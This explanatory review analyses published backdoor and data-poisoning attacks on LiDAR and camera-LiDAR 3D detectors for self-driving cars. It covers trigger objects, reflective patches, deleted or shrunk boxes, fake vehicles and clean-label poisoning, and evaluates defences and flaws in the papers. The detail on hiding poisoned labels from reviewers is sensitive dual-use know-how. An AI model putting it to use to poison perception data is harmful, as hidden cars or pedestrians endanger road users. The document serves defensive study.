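The detectors are also old. PIXOR, VoxelNet and PointPillars all date from around 2018. Parsons and Li's survey of newer designs includes hybrids such as PV-RCNN and detectors that use transformers to relate distant parts of a scene. A network that considers more of a car's surroundings might be harder to mislead with one object, or it might learn the trigger more reliably, and the 2022 results don't show which is more likely.

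No one appears to have published a direct repetition of the study on current detectors. The closest is a comparison in *MOBA*, where Chaturvedi and colleagues re-implemented the 2022 attack as a baseline for their own. On road data that they had collected themselves, it reached 43% on VoxelNet, 34% on SECOND and 40% on PointPillars, while their own attack reached between 90% and 94%. (Their text gives the 2022 attack an average of 49.72%, but in their table that number belongs to a different attack, on VoxelNet alone. The average of the three figures in the table is 39%.)

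These low figures don't refute the 2022 results, because the comparison changed two essential parts of the attack. Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the bulky roof object with their own small, flat trigger, and they tried to shrink the boxes around cars instead of removing them. The 2022 method relies on an object large enough to change a car's shape in the point cloud, so its poor performance without one is unsurprising. The three detectors in the comparison are also about as old as those in the original study.

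An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), challenged the 2022 method more directly. The researchers called the method's triggers impractical because they are large and easy to notice. They also claimed that deleting boxes is an ineffective way to train a disappearance attack because a missing box doesn't appear in the training objective, so they moved the boxes to wrong positions instead. But they didn't run the 2022 attack, and they overlooked that a car without a box still counts as background in training. In the later *MOBA*, Chaturvedi and colleagues deleted the boxes and reported a 95% success rate for disappearance on VoxelNet, which also contradicts the claim.

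The objection about size is stronger, but it applies more to the training data than to the street. Zhang and colleagues chose common objects because things like luggage on a car roof look ordinary in the street. In the training data, the same object sits on a clearly visible car that has no bounding box, and they concede that a person could easily spot this.

Later papers also disagree about how much the attacker has to know. Parsons and Li list the 2022 attack as "black-box", a term they reserve for attacks that assume no access to the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure. The label is wrong by that definition, because Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker knows the architecture. The random-position version comes close to a black-box attack, but its success rate with the large ball was 74% rather than 92%, and Zhang and colleagues report it only for PIXOR in simulation.

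## Why does the trigger's reflectivity matter?

An attacker who adds a simulated trigger to a scan has to decide how many points it has and how bright they are. On the road, these depend on the trigger's surface and on the laser's angle and distance. If the simulated trigger looks too different from the real one, the detector may learn a backdoor that the real trigger doesn't activate.

The 2022 attack was less prone to this problem because it used bulky objects. The version of PIXOR that Zhang and colleagues attacked recorded only whether a cell contained points, so the brightness of the points made no difference. Detectors such as VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars also use each point's reflection intensity. A small, flat trigger hardly changes the shape of a car, so its brightness may matter a good deal with these detectors.

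### How a surface reflects a laser

Surfaces reflect light in two ways. Specular reflection, as from a mirror, sends light off in a single direction. Diffuse reflection, as from a matt wall, scatters it in many directions. Most surfaces do both.

A mirror that faces the sensor squarely returns a very strong reflection. If it turns by 5 degrees, the reflected beam turns by 10, and at a distance of 20 metres it misses the sensor by about 3.5 metres. The sensor then records no points from the mirror. A diffuse surface returns less light at the best angle but continues to return some at other angles. For an ideal diffuse surface that is wider than the beam,

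received power ∝ *ρ* · cos *θ* / *d*²,

where *ρ* is the share of light the surface reflects, *θ* is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *d* is the distance. Turning the surface to 60 degrees halves the returning light. Moving it from 10 metres to 40 divides the light by 16, although many sensors correct their intensity readings for distance.

Angle also affects the number of points, because only about half as many pulses hit a flat patch when it is turned 60 degrees away from facing the sensor. A poor reflector can produce fewer points as well as dimmer ones, since a reflection too weak for the sensor to detect produces no point. Rain, dust and wear also change how the surface reflects. People can't reliably judge these effects by eye, because most automotive LiDARs use infrared light, and a surface that looks bright may reflect infrared poorly.

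In the worked example with the 1,100 cars, plain cars scored 0.99 after training and cars with the trigger scored 0.01, which corresponds to weights of about *b* = 4.6 and *w* = −9.2. The trigger signal *t* was always 0 or 1 in training. Suppose a real trigger is dimmer or sparser than the simulated one, so that the network's features respond only 40% as strongly and *t* is 0.4. The raw score is then 4.6 − 3.7 = 0.9, which gives a detection score of 0.71. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the detector reports the car. The car disappears only if *t* is above roughly 0.6.

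A purely digital attack doesn't face this problem. Parsons and Li, for example, give their trigger's points random intensities and keep them fixed while adjusting the points' positions. They also insert the trigger digitally during tests, so its intensities don't depend on any real surface. They say it is an open question whether their attack is practical with a physical object.

### BadLiDet

Li, Wen and colleagues (2023) presented the second attack on LiDAR detectors in *BadLiDet*, a year after the first. They called it a simple backdoor attack and presented it at the security conference TrustCom. According to Parsons and Li, the attack makes small changes to the raw point cloud and doesn't depend on the detector's design or on a particular trigger shape. It also alters the labels. Parsons and Li write that it achieved high success rates on several detectors, but they give no figures.

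Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the trigger less favourably, as a cluster of points placed by hand to resemble an object, without optimisation. They argue that such a trigger returns too few points to work reliably from different angles and distances. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a cluster that resembles an object has a shape. They also concern different questions, because an attack can work on many detectors when the attacker inserts the points digitally and still fail when a real surface has to produce them.

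### How MOBA simulates a reflective patch

*MOBA* is an attempt to close this gap. Its trigger is a flat patch with high diffuse reflectivity, and the attacker adds a simulated version of it to scans in a public data set. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or control its training, but Chaturvedi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the wavelength of the victim's laser, because reflectivity depends on it. They consider this realistic because manufacturers often publish the wavelength.

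To calculate the intensities, the researchers start from the Oren–Nayar model, a standard description of how rough surfaces scatter light. In this model, the amount of light that reaches an observer depends on the directions in which light arrives at and leaves the surface. The attacker can't know these directions in advance, so they average over them. The resulting formula depends only on how much light the surface scatters and how rough it is.

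Averaging makes the simulation easy, but it removes much of the realism the model was meant to add. Under the averaged formula, every point on the patch has the same intensity from every angle. The formula also treats the compass directions of incoming and outgoing light as unrelated. In a LiDAR, these directions nearly coincide because the laser and the light detector are almost in the same place. The calculated intensity is therefore a rough estimate for the surface.

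The simulation also adjusts for distance by giving a faraway patch fewer points. This adjustment matches the optics more closely than the intensity formula does.

### Results with a real patch

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the detectors on KITTI's 3,712 training scans, of which they poisoned 15%, or about 557. They then tested the detectors on about 500 samples they had recorded outdoors with a real patch on a vehicle. Their LiDAR was a different make from KITTI's, so the backdoor had to carry over from simulation to reality and from one sensor to another.

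The main experiment tried to shrink the box around the car instead of removing it. A box with half the correct length, width and height has an eighth of the correct volume, so its IoU with the true box is at most 0.125 and it counts as wrong at the usual thresholds. But the driving software still receives a box indicating that something is there, so the success rate for shrinking doesn't measure how often cars disappear.

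| ASR for shrinking boxes | VoxelNet | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 93.87% | 94.00% | 90.23% |
| MOBA without the intensity model | 84.35% | 57.14% | 53.06% |
| MOBA without the distance adjustment | 79.59% | 79.59% | 85.68% |
| BadLiDet, rebuilt with MOBA's patch | 49.72% | 40.17% | 46.17% |

The researchers tested disappearance on just one LiDAR-only detector, VoxelNet, where the attack succeeded in 95.33% of cases. They write that disappearance is harder to achieve than shrinking and that shrinking had the highest success rate, but their table shows the opposite. The claim does fit the sensor-fusion detector they also tested, on which disappearance worked much less often. On VoxelNet, the two results are only 1.5 points apart, too little to establish that either is easier.

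The attack became weaker with fewer poisoned scans. On VoxelNet, the success rate for shrinking boxes fell from 90% at a poisoning rate of 10% (about 371 scans) to 70% at 5% (about 186). The researchers call 5% a low rate and did not test lower rates.

The attack succeeded at similar rates from each viewing angle, with 91.67% from the left, 88.88% from straight on and 96.42% from the right. These percentages match 11 out of 12, 8 out of 9 and 27 out of 28, which add up to 46 out of 49, or 93.87%, exactly the main result for VoxelNet. Many of the paper's other percentages also match whole numbers out of 49. The main results therefore seem to come from about 49 samples, not 500, perhaps because the researchers divided their recordings among several patches. If so, one sample changes the straight-on result by 11 points, and the test is too small to show whether one angle is better than another.

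Each version of the attack had exactly the same success rate at close range as at far range, and a lower one at medium range. Nothing in the optics explains this pattern. It could be due to chance in small samples or a mistake in the table. The researchers don't comment on it.

It is also unclear what the success rate for shrinking boxes measures. Chaturvedi and colleagues define it as the proportion by which the boxes become smaller, which would make 93.87% an average reduction in size. The fractions of 49 suggest they counted samples instead. If so, they must have used a cut-off for how much a box had to shrink, but they don't give one.

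The mAP on scans with the patch avoids this ambiguity. With the MOBA backdoor, it was 9.45% for VoxelNet, 0.82% for SECOND and 7.07% for PointPillars. With a rebuilt BadLiDet backdoor, it was between 71% and 78%. The study doesn't report how a benign detector handles a car with the patch, but the BadLiDet detectors provide a partial control. They still detected most cars accurately with the patch in place, so the patch itself can't explain why mAP fell so low under MOBA. For clean data, the study reports only that mAP remained at about 90%, without a benign detector for comparison.

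### Do the simulated intensities have to be realistic?

The researchers argue that realistic intensities are essential to the attack. They tested this on MVX-Net, a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera, by changing how they set the intensities of the simulated patch:

| Intensities in the training data | ASR for shrinking boxes | Equivalent out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the reflection model | 95.91% | 47 |
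| Random | 91.83% | 45 |
| None | 81.63% | 40 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 79.59% | 39 |

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that omitting the intensities or modelling them inaccurately makes the attack significantly less successful. But random intensities, which are about as inaccurate as a model can be, worked almost as well as calculated ones. If the test used 49 samples, the difference is two samples, which could easily be due to chance.

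The fixed-value result is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. The averaged formula gives every point on the patch the same intensity, so the first row of the table also uses a fixed value, but a different one. The choice of value may matter, as the researchers would expect, but random values did much better than 0.5 without matching any surface. The variation may train the detector to respond to patches of many brightnesses, including the real one, though the study doesn't test this. Since the attack worked about 80% of the time with no intensities, the positions of the extra points must have provided much of the signal.

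Intensity appears to matter more on the LiDAR-only detectors. Removing the intensity model lowered the score by about 37 points on both SECOND and PointPillars and by about 10 on VoxelNet. The paper's text reports a loss of 10–15% from removing either part of the simulation, well below the largest drop in the table. MVX-Net scored the same without the intensity model as it did with no intensities, so those two settings are probably the same. If so, the 37-point drop shows that SECOND and PointPillars learn the backdoor better when the patch has some intensity, but not that the intensity has to be physically correct. Showing that would require testing random intensities on these detectors as well, and the researchers report no such test.

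On PointPillars, the attack without the intensity model succeeded only 53% of the time, yet mAP on scans with the patch was 0.20%, even lower than with the full attack. If almost half the boxes had remained correct, mAP should have been far above zero. The backdoor may have moved or distorted many boxes in ways that the researchers didn't count as success. Measured by mAP, removing the intensity model did not weaken the attack on this detector.

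A separate experiment compared real patches with different surfaces. The patch with the highest diffuse reflectivity had a success rate of 95.91%. Three duller matt patches reached between 46% and 51%, and two mirror-like patches reached 78.43% and 37.25%. The first result agrees with the optics, since a strong diffuse reflector should remain visible from most angles. The 41-point gap between the mirror-like patches is harder to explain, because the researchers reported almost the same average specular reflectance (0.94 and 0.92) and diffuse reflectance (0.02 and 0.03) for both.

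Chaturvedi and colleagues chose a surface using a score that weighted specular reflectance at 0.2 and diffuse reflectance at 0.8. The surface that ranked second on this score had the lowest success rate. The ranking is also fragile, because raising the specular weight to 0.26 would have put both mirror-like surfaces ahead of the chosen one. The researchers describe the score as a heuristic, and their experiment gives little reason to trust it beyond its first choice.

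They also don't say whether they trained a new detector for each surface. If they used one detector, trained on a simulation of the best surface, the other patches were at a disadvantage because they didn't match the training data. The experiment would then measure how well each patch resembled the simulation, and a duller patch might have done better with a detector trained for it.

### The comparison with earlier attacks

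Chaturvedi and colleagues claim in their abstract a success rate of 93.50%, more than 41% better than earlier methods. The 93.50% is the average of four box-shrinking results, from the three LiDAR-only detectors and MVX-Net, and includes no disappearance results.

The second number appears to be based on two mistaken averages. The text gives the 2022 attack an average of 49.72%, which is actually BadLiDet's result on VoxelNet. It gives BadLiDet an average of 43.28%, which is the 2022 attack's result on VoxelNet, instead of the correct 45.35%. Averaging the two mistaken figures with the score of the third baseline, the camera-based BadFusion, gives 52.09%, which is 41.41 points below 93.50%. With the correct averages, the gap would be about 44 points, so the mistake makes MOBA look slightly less successful than it does in the paper's own table. The version that Chaturvedi and colleagues published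 in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026 still contains the mistake.

Even with the averages corrected, the comparison is unfair because the rebuilt 2022 attack lacked its bulky object. Switching to MOBA's flat patch may have hurt BadLiDet less if BadLiDet really works with triggers of any shape, and it did score about 6 points higher than the 2022 attack on each of the three detectors. But competitors rebuilt Li and colleagues' attack with a different trigger and tested it on their own recordings, so its score of 40% to 50% doesn't establish how well the original would work on the road.

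## Why is poisoned data hard to spot?

In the simplest disappearance attack, each poisoned training scan shows a car without a bounding box. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who noticed the missing box would probably suspect poisoning, but public driving data sets already lack many boxes for innocent reasons. Some attacks also avoid leaving a recognisable car without a box. Zhang and colleagues also tried attaching the trigger to clusters of points that people don't recognise as cars, and Parsons and Li left every label correct.

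### Ordinary errors as cover

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how many objects were unlabelled in four well-known data sets. For KITTI, crowd workers marked the visible objects in the 7,481 training images, drew a box around each and voted on its class, with at least 11 votes per object. The number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Three experts then checked a random sample of 600 images and found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new labels missed 11.6%.

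These figures make KITTI look worse than it is, because they count objects in regions that its makers deliberately marked "don't care" instead of labelling. Penquitt and colleagues therefore also did a separate count of only the clear cases, meaning objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had at least 80% support.

| Error in KITTI's original labels | All objects | Clear cases only |
|---|---|---|
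| Missing box | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| Badly placed box | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) |
| Wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) |

The percentages are relative to the number of original boxes. A car just under 30 metres away is about 40 pixels tall in a KITTI image, so cars close to the sensor seldom lack a box, whereas small or partly hidden objects often do. Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, had fewer missing boxes overall (8.4%) but slightly more clear cases (3.6%).

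Other counts differ widely because researchers disagree about what an error is. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. *AutoVDC* (2025), which checked labels with AI models that process both images and text, identified only 39 genuine errors in its KITTI test set after filtering. Some of those were boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. A LiDAR might still have measured such objects, so a label that counts as an error in a camera data set can be correct in a LiDAR one.

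All three studies examined labels on camera images, but LiDAR detectors train on 3D boxes. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined two public data sets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and found some 3D boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres. The errors arise because a LiDAR measures different parts of a scene at slightly different times. A car travelling at 90 km/h moves 2.5 metres during a scan that takes a tenth of a second. For a car 4 metres long, a box shifted that far along its length has an IoU of only 0.23 with the correct box.

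An attacker who moves bounding boxes instead of deleting them can stay within the range of honest labeling mistakes. But these mistakes mostly affect fast-moving objects, so a badly misplaced box on a parked car would still be suspicious.

How well ordinary labeling errors hide deleted boxes depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose each scan contains about four cars. At the 2022 study's 14% rate, the attacker deletes the boxes of two-thirds of the cars in 519 scans, or about 1,400 boxes. If clear omissions are as common in the 3,187 clean scans as in KITTI as a whole, those scans contain about 410, so the attack more than quadruples the total. At a 2% rate, the attacker deletes about 170 boxes and raises the total by roughly 40%. A developer who doesn't know how many errors to expect could easily overlook that increase.

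Accidental omissions are far from perfect cover for the attacker's omissions, because they affect all sorts of objects, whereas the attacker's all affect cars with a similar object on the roof. Someone who saw a few dozen of the attacker's omissions side by side would probably notice the pattern, but would first have to find them among hundreds or thousands of other errors.

### Fake vehicles

The second version of the 2022 attack uses what Zhang and colleagues call fake vehicles, clusters of points that don't look like cars to a person but produce car-like features in the attacker's surrogate model. This is possible because people judge a cluster by its overall shape, while a detector relies on numerical features that quite different arrangements of points can share. The researchers used the surrogate to find arrangements that didn't look like a real car but had similar features, and placed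 them where they blended in with their surroundings.

The fake vehicles carry the trigger and have no bounding boxes. Every real car keeps its box, so a reviewer who looks for unlabelled cars finds nothing wrong. The detector still learns to treat car-like features as background when they appear with the trigger. When a real car carries the trigger on the road, its features are similar enough that the detector treats it as background too.

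In simulation, the attack succeeded on 63% of cars when the researchers added one fake vehicle for each real car in the poisoned scans, 70% with two and 75% with three. Recall on clean data fell by 5, 5 and 7 percentage points. Deleting the boxes of real cars, with the same large ball as the trigger, succeeded on 92%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the remaining mismatch between the features of fake and real vehicles.

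The difference was smaller in the road tests. With fake vehicles in the training data, the detector missed the Honda in 94% of frames with the luggage bag and 89% with the ball, 2 and 8 points lower than with deleted boxes. When the researchers replaced the bag with a suitcase, the detector missed the car in 65% of frames, and the gap was largest, at 11 points. As with deleted boxes, these results come from a single car at close range.

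The researchers surveyed 50 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, to find out whether they would notice the fake vehicles. The survey used 50 poisoned scans, which contained 213 fake vehicles as well as real ones. Ten participants viewed each scan and were asked to identify all the vehicles in it. They correctly recognised the fake vehicles in only 13.5% of the observations.

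Zhang and colleagues conclude that such samples are difficult to detect during training, but their survey is weak evidence for this. The participants were crowd workers, not trained annotators, and many had probably never seen a point cloud before. The study also doesn't report how often they recognised the real cars. Recognising 13.5% of the fakes would be impressively low if they found 95% of the real cars, but if they found only 30%, it would mostly show that untrained people have trouble reading LiDAR scans.

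A professional annotator can usually rotate the point cloud and compare it with a simultaneous camera image, which would show empty road or a hedge where the fake vehicle is supposed to be. The participants were also looking for vehicles, whereas a security reviewer would look for clusters that seem out of place.

The number of fake vehicles matters too. The survey scans contained about four fakes each on average, which could mean three copies of one or two real cars or one copy each of four. Zhang and colleagues don't say which they used. If they made one copy of each car, they tested how hard the attack is to spot using its weaker version, which has a 63% success rate. The version with a 75% success rate would give a reviewer three times as many fakes to notice.

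### Clean-label poisoning with MIRAGE

A reviewer who recognises a fake vehicle as a car can see that its bounding box is missing. A clean-label attack leaves no labelling errors to find, even for a reviewer who recognises every object. In MIRAGE, which Parsons and Li described in June 2026, the trigger appears on correctly labelled cars in the training data. The attack is meant to make the detector report a car when a pedestrian or cyclist later carries the trigger. Parsons and Li list only one other clean-label attack on LiDAR detectors, BadMDA, which requires inside access to a system in which vehicles share perception data.

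Correct labels do little to teach a detector such a rule. In the worked example, the weight *w* determined how the trigger changed a car's score. Suppose the detector already gives every car a score of 0.99. A car with the trigger and no box pushes *w* down with a strength of 0.99, because its label contradicts the score. A car with the trigger and a correct box pushes *w* up with a strength of only 0.01, because its score is almost right. A dirty-label attack relies mainly on wrong labels to teach the rule, and a clean-label attacker can't use them.

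Parsons and Li used a trigger that detectors already tend to treat as evidence of a car. They trained a surrogate model to recognise only cars, then adjusted the trigger's points until the model detected a car at the trigger's position. According to the researchers, the resulting trigger reproduces local cues that detectors use to recognise a car, such as point density and surface curvature, without resembling a whole car.

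In training, the trigger appears only on objects labelled "car", so a detector can treat it as further evidence of a car without making mistakes. When the trigger is on a pedestrian, it still counts as evidence of a car, and the pedestrian usually has few LiDAR points to outweigh it. The detector may then report a car in the pedestrian's place, or report nothing if the trigger disrupts the pedestrian's features without producing a convincing car.

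For the main test, the researchers altered 16 of 3,260 training scans (0.5%) by adding the trigger to one car in each. They trained an existing PointPillars detector further on the altered set, then tested it on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists with the trigger.

| Result on PointPillars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as a car | 63% | 83% | 73% |
| Vanished | 37% | 15% | 26% |
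| Still detected | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Poisoning more scans helped the attack surprisingly little. The researchers tried 360 combinations of settings, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 15%, and the best made the detector label 83% of the pedestrians and cyclists as cars. The attack made the SECOND detector label 47.5% as cars and miss 27%, although Parsons and Li poisoned 10% of the scans and used looser criteria for success.

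MIRAGE is mainly designed to cause misclassification, and a pedestrian reported as a car at least gives the driving software something to avoid, even if it predicts the wrong kind of movement. But whether an object counts as misclassified or vanished depends on the confidence threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.1 and counts any car box within 3 metres of the trigger. Parsons and Li note that a higher threshold turns some misclassifications into disappearances, because the weaker car boxes drop out and the pedestrian remains undetected. More than 26% would therefore have vanished at a higher threshold.

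After the further training, the detector's mAP on clean data was 57.5%, down 6.1 percentage points. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this loss to the training itself. Their other results support this, since mAP fell by roughly 5 to 9 points across all 360 settings, even with very few poisoned scans. However, they don't report the obvious control, which is to give the detector the same further training on unaltered scans. A developer who compared the detector before and after would notice the loss but might also blame the training.

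The study has limits besides the lack of a physical test. Parsons and Li used a single training seed, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They also developed the trigger on a group of scans that included the 16 they poisoned. An attacker who could only leave an object in the street wouldn't know in advance which scans would capture it.

It is also uncertain how much the 16 poisoned scans contributed. The researchers designed the trigger to look like a car to a detector, but they don't report how a detector trained on clean data reacts to it. Even an unoptimised cluster of the same size stopped PointPillars from finding any of the pedestrians and cyclists. Part of MIRAGE may therefore be an evasion attack, which would work without any poisoning. This could explain why so few poisoned scans were enough, even though clean-label attacks usually need more than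 dirty-label attacks do.

### What could checks on the data catch?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes defences against poisoning, including access controls, checks that remove suspicious samples, and records of the data's origin and any changes to it. NIST also warns that researchers developed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. Parsons and Li discuss several defences but test none, and Zhang and colleagues test only one, so we have to judge most checks from how the attacks work.

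Provenance records list who recorded and labelled each scan, and a digital fingerprint of each file shows whether anyone has altered it since. Comparing fingerprints with those of the original KITTI files would reveal all 16 poisoned scans in the MIRAGE experiment, because Parsons and Li added the trigger to existing files. Fingerprints wouldn't help against the contributor in the 2022 study, who alters the scans before submitting them.

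Provenance records offer some protection from an attacker who tampers with files but almost none from one who only changes the scene. If the trigger were a real object that a company's own vehicle drove past, the record would be accurate in every respect. Parsons and Li aren't consistent about which attacker they mean. Their threat model lets the attacker compromise data collection or the distribution of a data set, but their conclusion describes someone who can't submit samples and can only place an object in a public space.

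Records of who supplied each scan also make missing boxes easier to interpret. In the estimate for a 2% poisoning rate, 170 deleted boxes raised the total number of missing boxes in the data set by about 40%. If one contributor supplied all 65 poisoned scans, honest errors would explain only about eight clear omissions in those scans, so the contributor's total would be more than twenty times the expected number. The contrast would be weaker if the contributor also supplied many clean scans. Once a developer confirms that one scan is poisoned, the developer can use the records to find other scans from the same source.

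Independent re-annotation works well against deleted boxes, even when it's incomplete. In the worked example, restoring 30 of the 100 missing boxes would raise the best score for cars with the trigger from almost zero to 0.30, the threshold for reporting a car, and restoring 90 would raise it to 0.90. Real detectors won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it suggests that each restored box weakens the backdoor, even if the reviewer thinks the omission was accidental.

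Software can suggest where to look for label errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods that compare labels with a detector's output, and the best ranked unmatched detections by confidence. On KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its warnings were correct, so reviewers would have to check about 34,000 warnings to find about 19,000 errors. Three other, more elaborate methods found 16% to 34% of the errors.

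A detector trained on the poisoned data has learned to ignore the cars whose boxes are missing, so it wouldn't flag them. The developer needs a detector trained on different data, preferably from sources the attacker couldn't have reached.

The reviewers also have to work carefully and not let the existing labels influence them. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found that poor re-annotation can add more errors than it removes. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators in some data sets tended to agree with a class suggested to them, although this effect was weak or absent in KITTI.

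Re-annotation helps much less against the other attacks. If reviewers recognised and boxed 13.5% of the fake vehicles, as the survey participants might have done, the best score in the worked example would rise only to about 0.14. With MIRAGE, reviewers would find that every label is correct.

Checks across frames rely on real objects not suddenly appearing or disappearing. If a parked car has a box in nine consecutive scans but not the tenth, someone has probably made a mistake or deleted the box. A fake vehicle or digital MIRAGE trigger inserted into a single scan would be missing from the scans before and after it. But an attacker who supplies a whole sequence can leave a car unlabelled throughout, and a physical trigger would move with its car just as luggage does.

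This kind of check needs sequences of scans. KITTI's detection set contains individually selected scans, so a developer would have to go back to the longer recordings they came from. The check also has to tolerate ordinary errors, such as boxes that lag a metre or two behind fast-moving cars.

Outlier screening looks for samples that differ from the rest in their raw points or in the features a network computes from them. NIST reports that screening by features has worked for image networks, but that it works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is subtle. Two common methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

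Parsons and Li expect these methods to struggle with LiDAR as well. They argue that a trigger occupies only a small part of a scan, so the features of the ordinary objects around it dilute its effect. They also point out that the methods need one label per sample, whereas a detector produces many boxes. The second problem is real, but the first may be less serious than they suggest, because a developer could compute features for each labelled car instead of each scan, and the MIRAGE trigger adds many points to a car.

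Poisoned data may be easier to spot in the raw points. Parsons and Li consider searching for small clusters of extremely bright points on cars, but expect many false alarms because traffic signs also produce such points throughout KITTI. This search would target a future physical trigger, since the one they tested had random intensities. For the tested trigger, they added about 1,000 points each time and describe no adjustment for distance, so comparing each car's point count with its distance should expose many of the poisoned cars. A physical trigger would pass this check because it would return fewer points from further away, but no one has shown that MIRAGE still works with such a trigger.

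A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a gap in the point cloud behind it, but a fake vehicle inserted by software may not have a matching gap. Zhang and colleagues simulated how the laser would strike the trigger, but they made the fake vehicles by altering the points of real cars and moving them elsewhere in the scan. They didn't test whether checking for these gaps would reveal the fakes.

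No statistical test can identify every backdoor, because some innocent patterns in data look the same. NIST cites research showing that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features without assumptions about the attack. If annotators happened to overlook every car with a certain kind of roof rack, the model would learn to miss those cars, as it would after a disappearance attack. In both cases the developer would need to find the unlabelled cars and add the missing bounding boxes.

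A developer who can't find the poisoned scans can try to outweigh them by adding scans in which cars with objects on their roofs are correctly labelled. Zhang and colleagues tested only this defence. They added as many of these scans as there were poisoned ones, using balls, cylinders and box-shaped objects of random sizes in random positions. The attack's success rate with the luggage bag fell from 94% to 77%. When they instead used only box-shaped objects, which were closer to the bag's shape, the rate fell to 72%.

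In the worked example, an equal number of correctly labelled cars was enough to offset the poisoned ones, but both groups carried exactly the same object. The real detector could distinguish most of the added objects from the bag, so it learned to detect cars with those objects and still missed most cars with the bag.

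## Do cameras or other vehicles reveal the missed object?

A car with a bag or a reflective patch on it still looks like a car in a photograph, so if a backdoor hides it from a LiDAR detector, a camera or another vehicle nearby might reveal the mistake. That depends on how the system combines its information. A separately trained camera detector has a good chance of finding the car, but a single model trained on both inputs can learn to ignore the car even when the image is clear.

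### Two detectors or one

In late fusion, one detector processes the point cloud, another processes the camera image, and the driving software compares their boxes. Suppose the LiDAR detector misses 95% of cars with the trigger, and the camera detector independently misses 10% of them. If the software reacts to a box from either detector, it misses 9.5% of these cars. If it requires a box from both, it misses 95.5%, slightly more than with LiDAR alone. A developer may still prefer the stricter rule, because each detector sometimes reports objects that don't exist, and braking for all of them is also dangerous.

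Many newer systems instead combine the two inputs inside one network, trained with one set of labels. In the worked example with the 1,100 cars, a plain car needed a raw score of about 4.6 to reach a detection score of 0.99. Suppose that in a fused model, 3.0 of this comes from the camera and 1.6 from the LiDAR. A car with a LiDAR trigger has an equally clear image, so the camera still contributes 3.0. But the car has no box in the labels, and the loss has no term that rewards agreement with the image, so training makes the trigger's weight *w* more negative until it outweighs both contributions. At *w* = −9.2, the raw score is −4.6 and the detection score is 0.01, the same as without a camera.

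A separate camera detector would do better even if it trained on the same poisoned labels, as long as the trigger appeared only in the point clouds. In the images, the 100 cars without boxes would look like the 1,000 with boxes, so training would push the detector to score all of them at about 0.91, the fraction with boxes, and it would report them.

This protection disappears if the training images also show the trigger, as they would if the attacker recorded a real car with a bag on its roof. The camera detector could then learn the same backdoor unless its labels came from another source. Data sets often store camera and LiDAR labels together. KITTI, for example, lists an object's 2D and 3D boxes on the same line of a file, so deleting that line removes both.

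Camera detectors can also have backdoors. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of one such attack, lists several earlier ones, including a physical attack that could make a detector report false objects or miss real ones. An attacker who wanted to defeat separate LiDAR and camera detectors would have to poison both data sets, which is harder than poisoning one but still possible.

### A LiDAR trigger with a clean image

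Chaturvedi and colleagues tested camera-LiDAR fusion in *MOBA* using MVX-Net, a detector that adds camera features to the LiDAR-only VoxelNet. They added their simulated reflective patch to the point clouds and changed the labels, but left the matching camera images unaltered. They then tested the detector on their own outdoor recordings, where the real patch was visible to both the camera and the LiDAR.

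The 95.91% success rate on this detector is for shrinking boxes. The disappearance result is in the appendix, and it is much lower:

| Aim of the MOBA attack | VoxelNet (LiDAR only) | MVX-Net (LiDAR and camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the box | 93.87% | 95.91% |
| Make the box disappear | 95.33% | 58.33% |

MVX-Net builds on VoxelNet, so comparing the two is the closest thing to a direct test of whether adding a camera helps. The camera seems to have helped the detector keep a box around the car, but not get the box's size right. That would make sense, since an image gives strong evidence that a car is there but weaker evidence of its size and distance.

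Most of the remaining boxes were probably too inaccurate to count as correct, though, so they may not have been much use. The researchers report that mAP on scans with the patch fell by 99.77% in the disappearance test. It should have stayed well above zero if the detector had still placed correct boxes around the other 42% of cars.

The sample is also small. The 58.33% rate matches 28 out of 48, or even 7 out of 12. The researchers report no repeated training runs. They also don't test a benign MVX-Net on the same recordings, so we can't tell how many boxes it would have lost or misplaced.

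Adding a camera may also force the attacker to poison more data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack's success rate was 65% on MVX-Net, which uses a camera and LiDAR, and 70% on VoxelNet, which uses only LiDAR. At 10%, the success rates were 69% and 90%, and at 15% there was no difference. These figures appear to be for shrinking boxes, since the 15% results match those in the table.

### BadFusion puts the trigger in the image

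A fused model may also be vulnerable to a trigger in the camera image, even when the point cloud is clean. Chaturvedi and colleagues had already tested this in *BadFusion*, presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2024. Their trigger is a small patch of colour in the camera image, and the LiDAR data stay unaltered. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or control its training.

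MVX-Net discards most of a camera trigger when it fuses the image with LiDAR data. It projects each LiDAR point onto the image and attaches the camera features at that position to the point, ignoring the parts of the image where no point lands. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that usually only about 25 to 35 of a patch's 225 pixels matched a LiDAR point, and that the matching pixels changed from one image to the next. Fusion therefore keeps only scattered fragments of a detailed pattern that would fool a camera detector. The researchers designed their trigger to remain recognisable after this loss.

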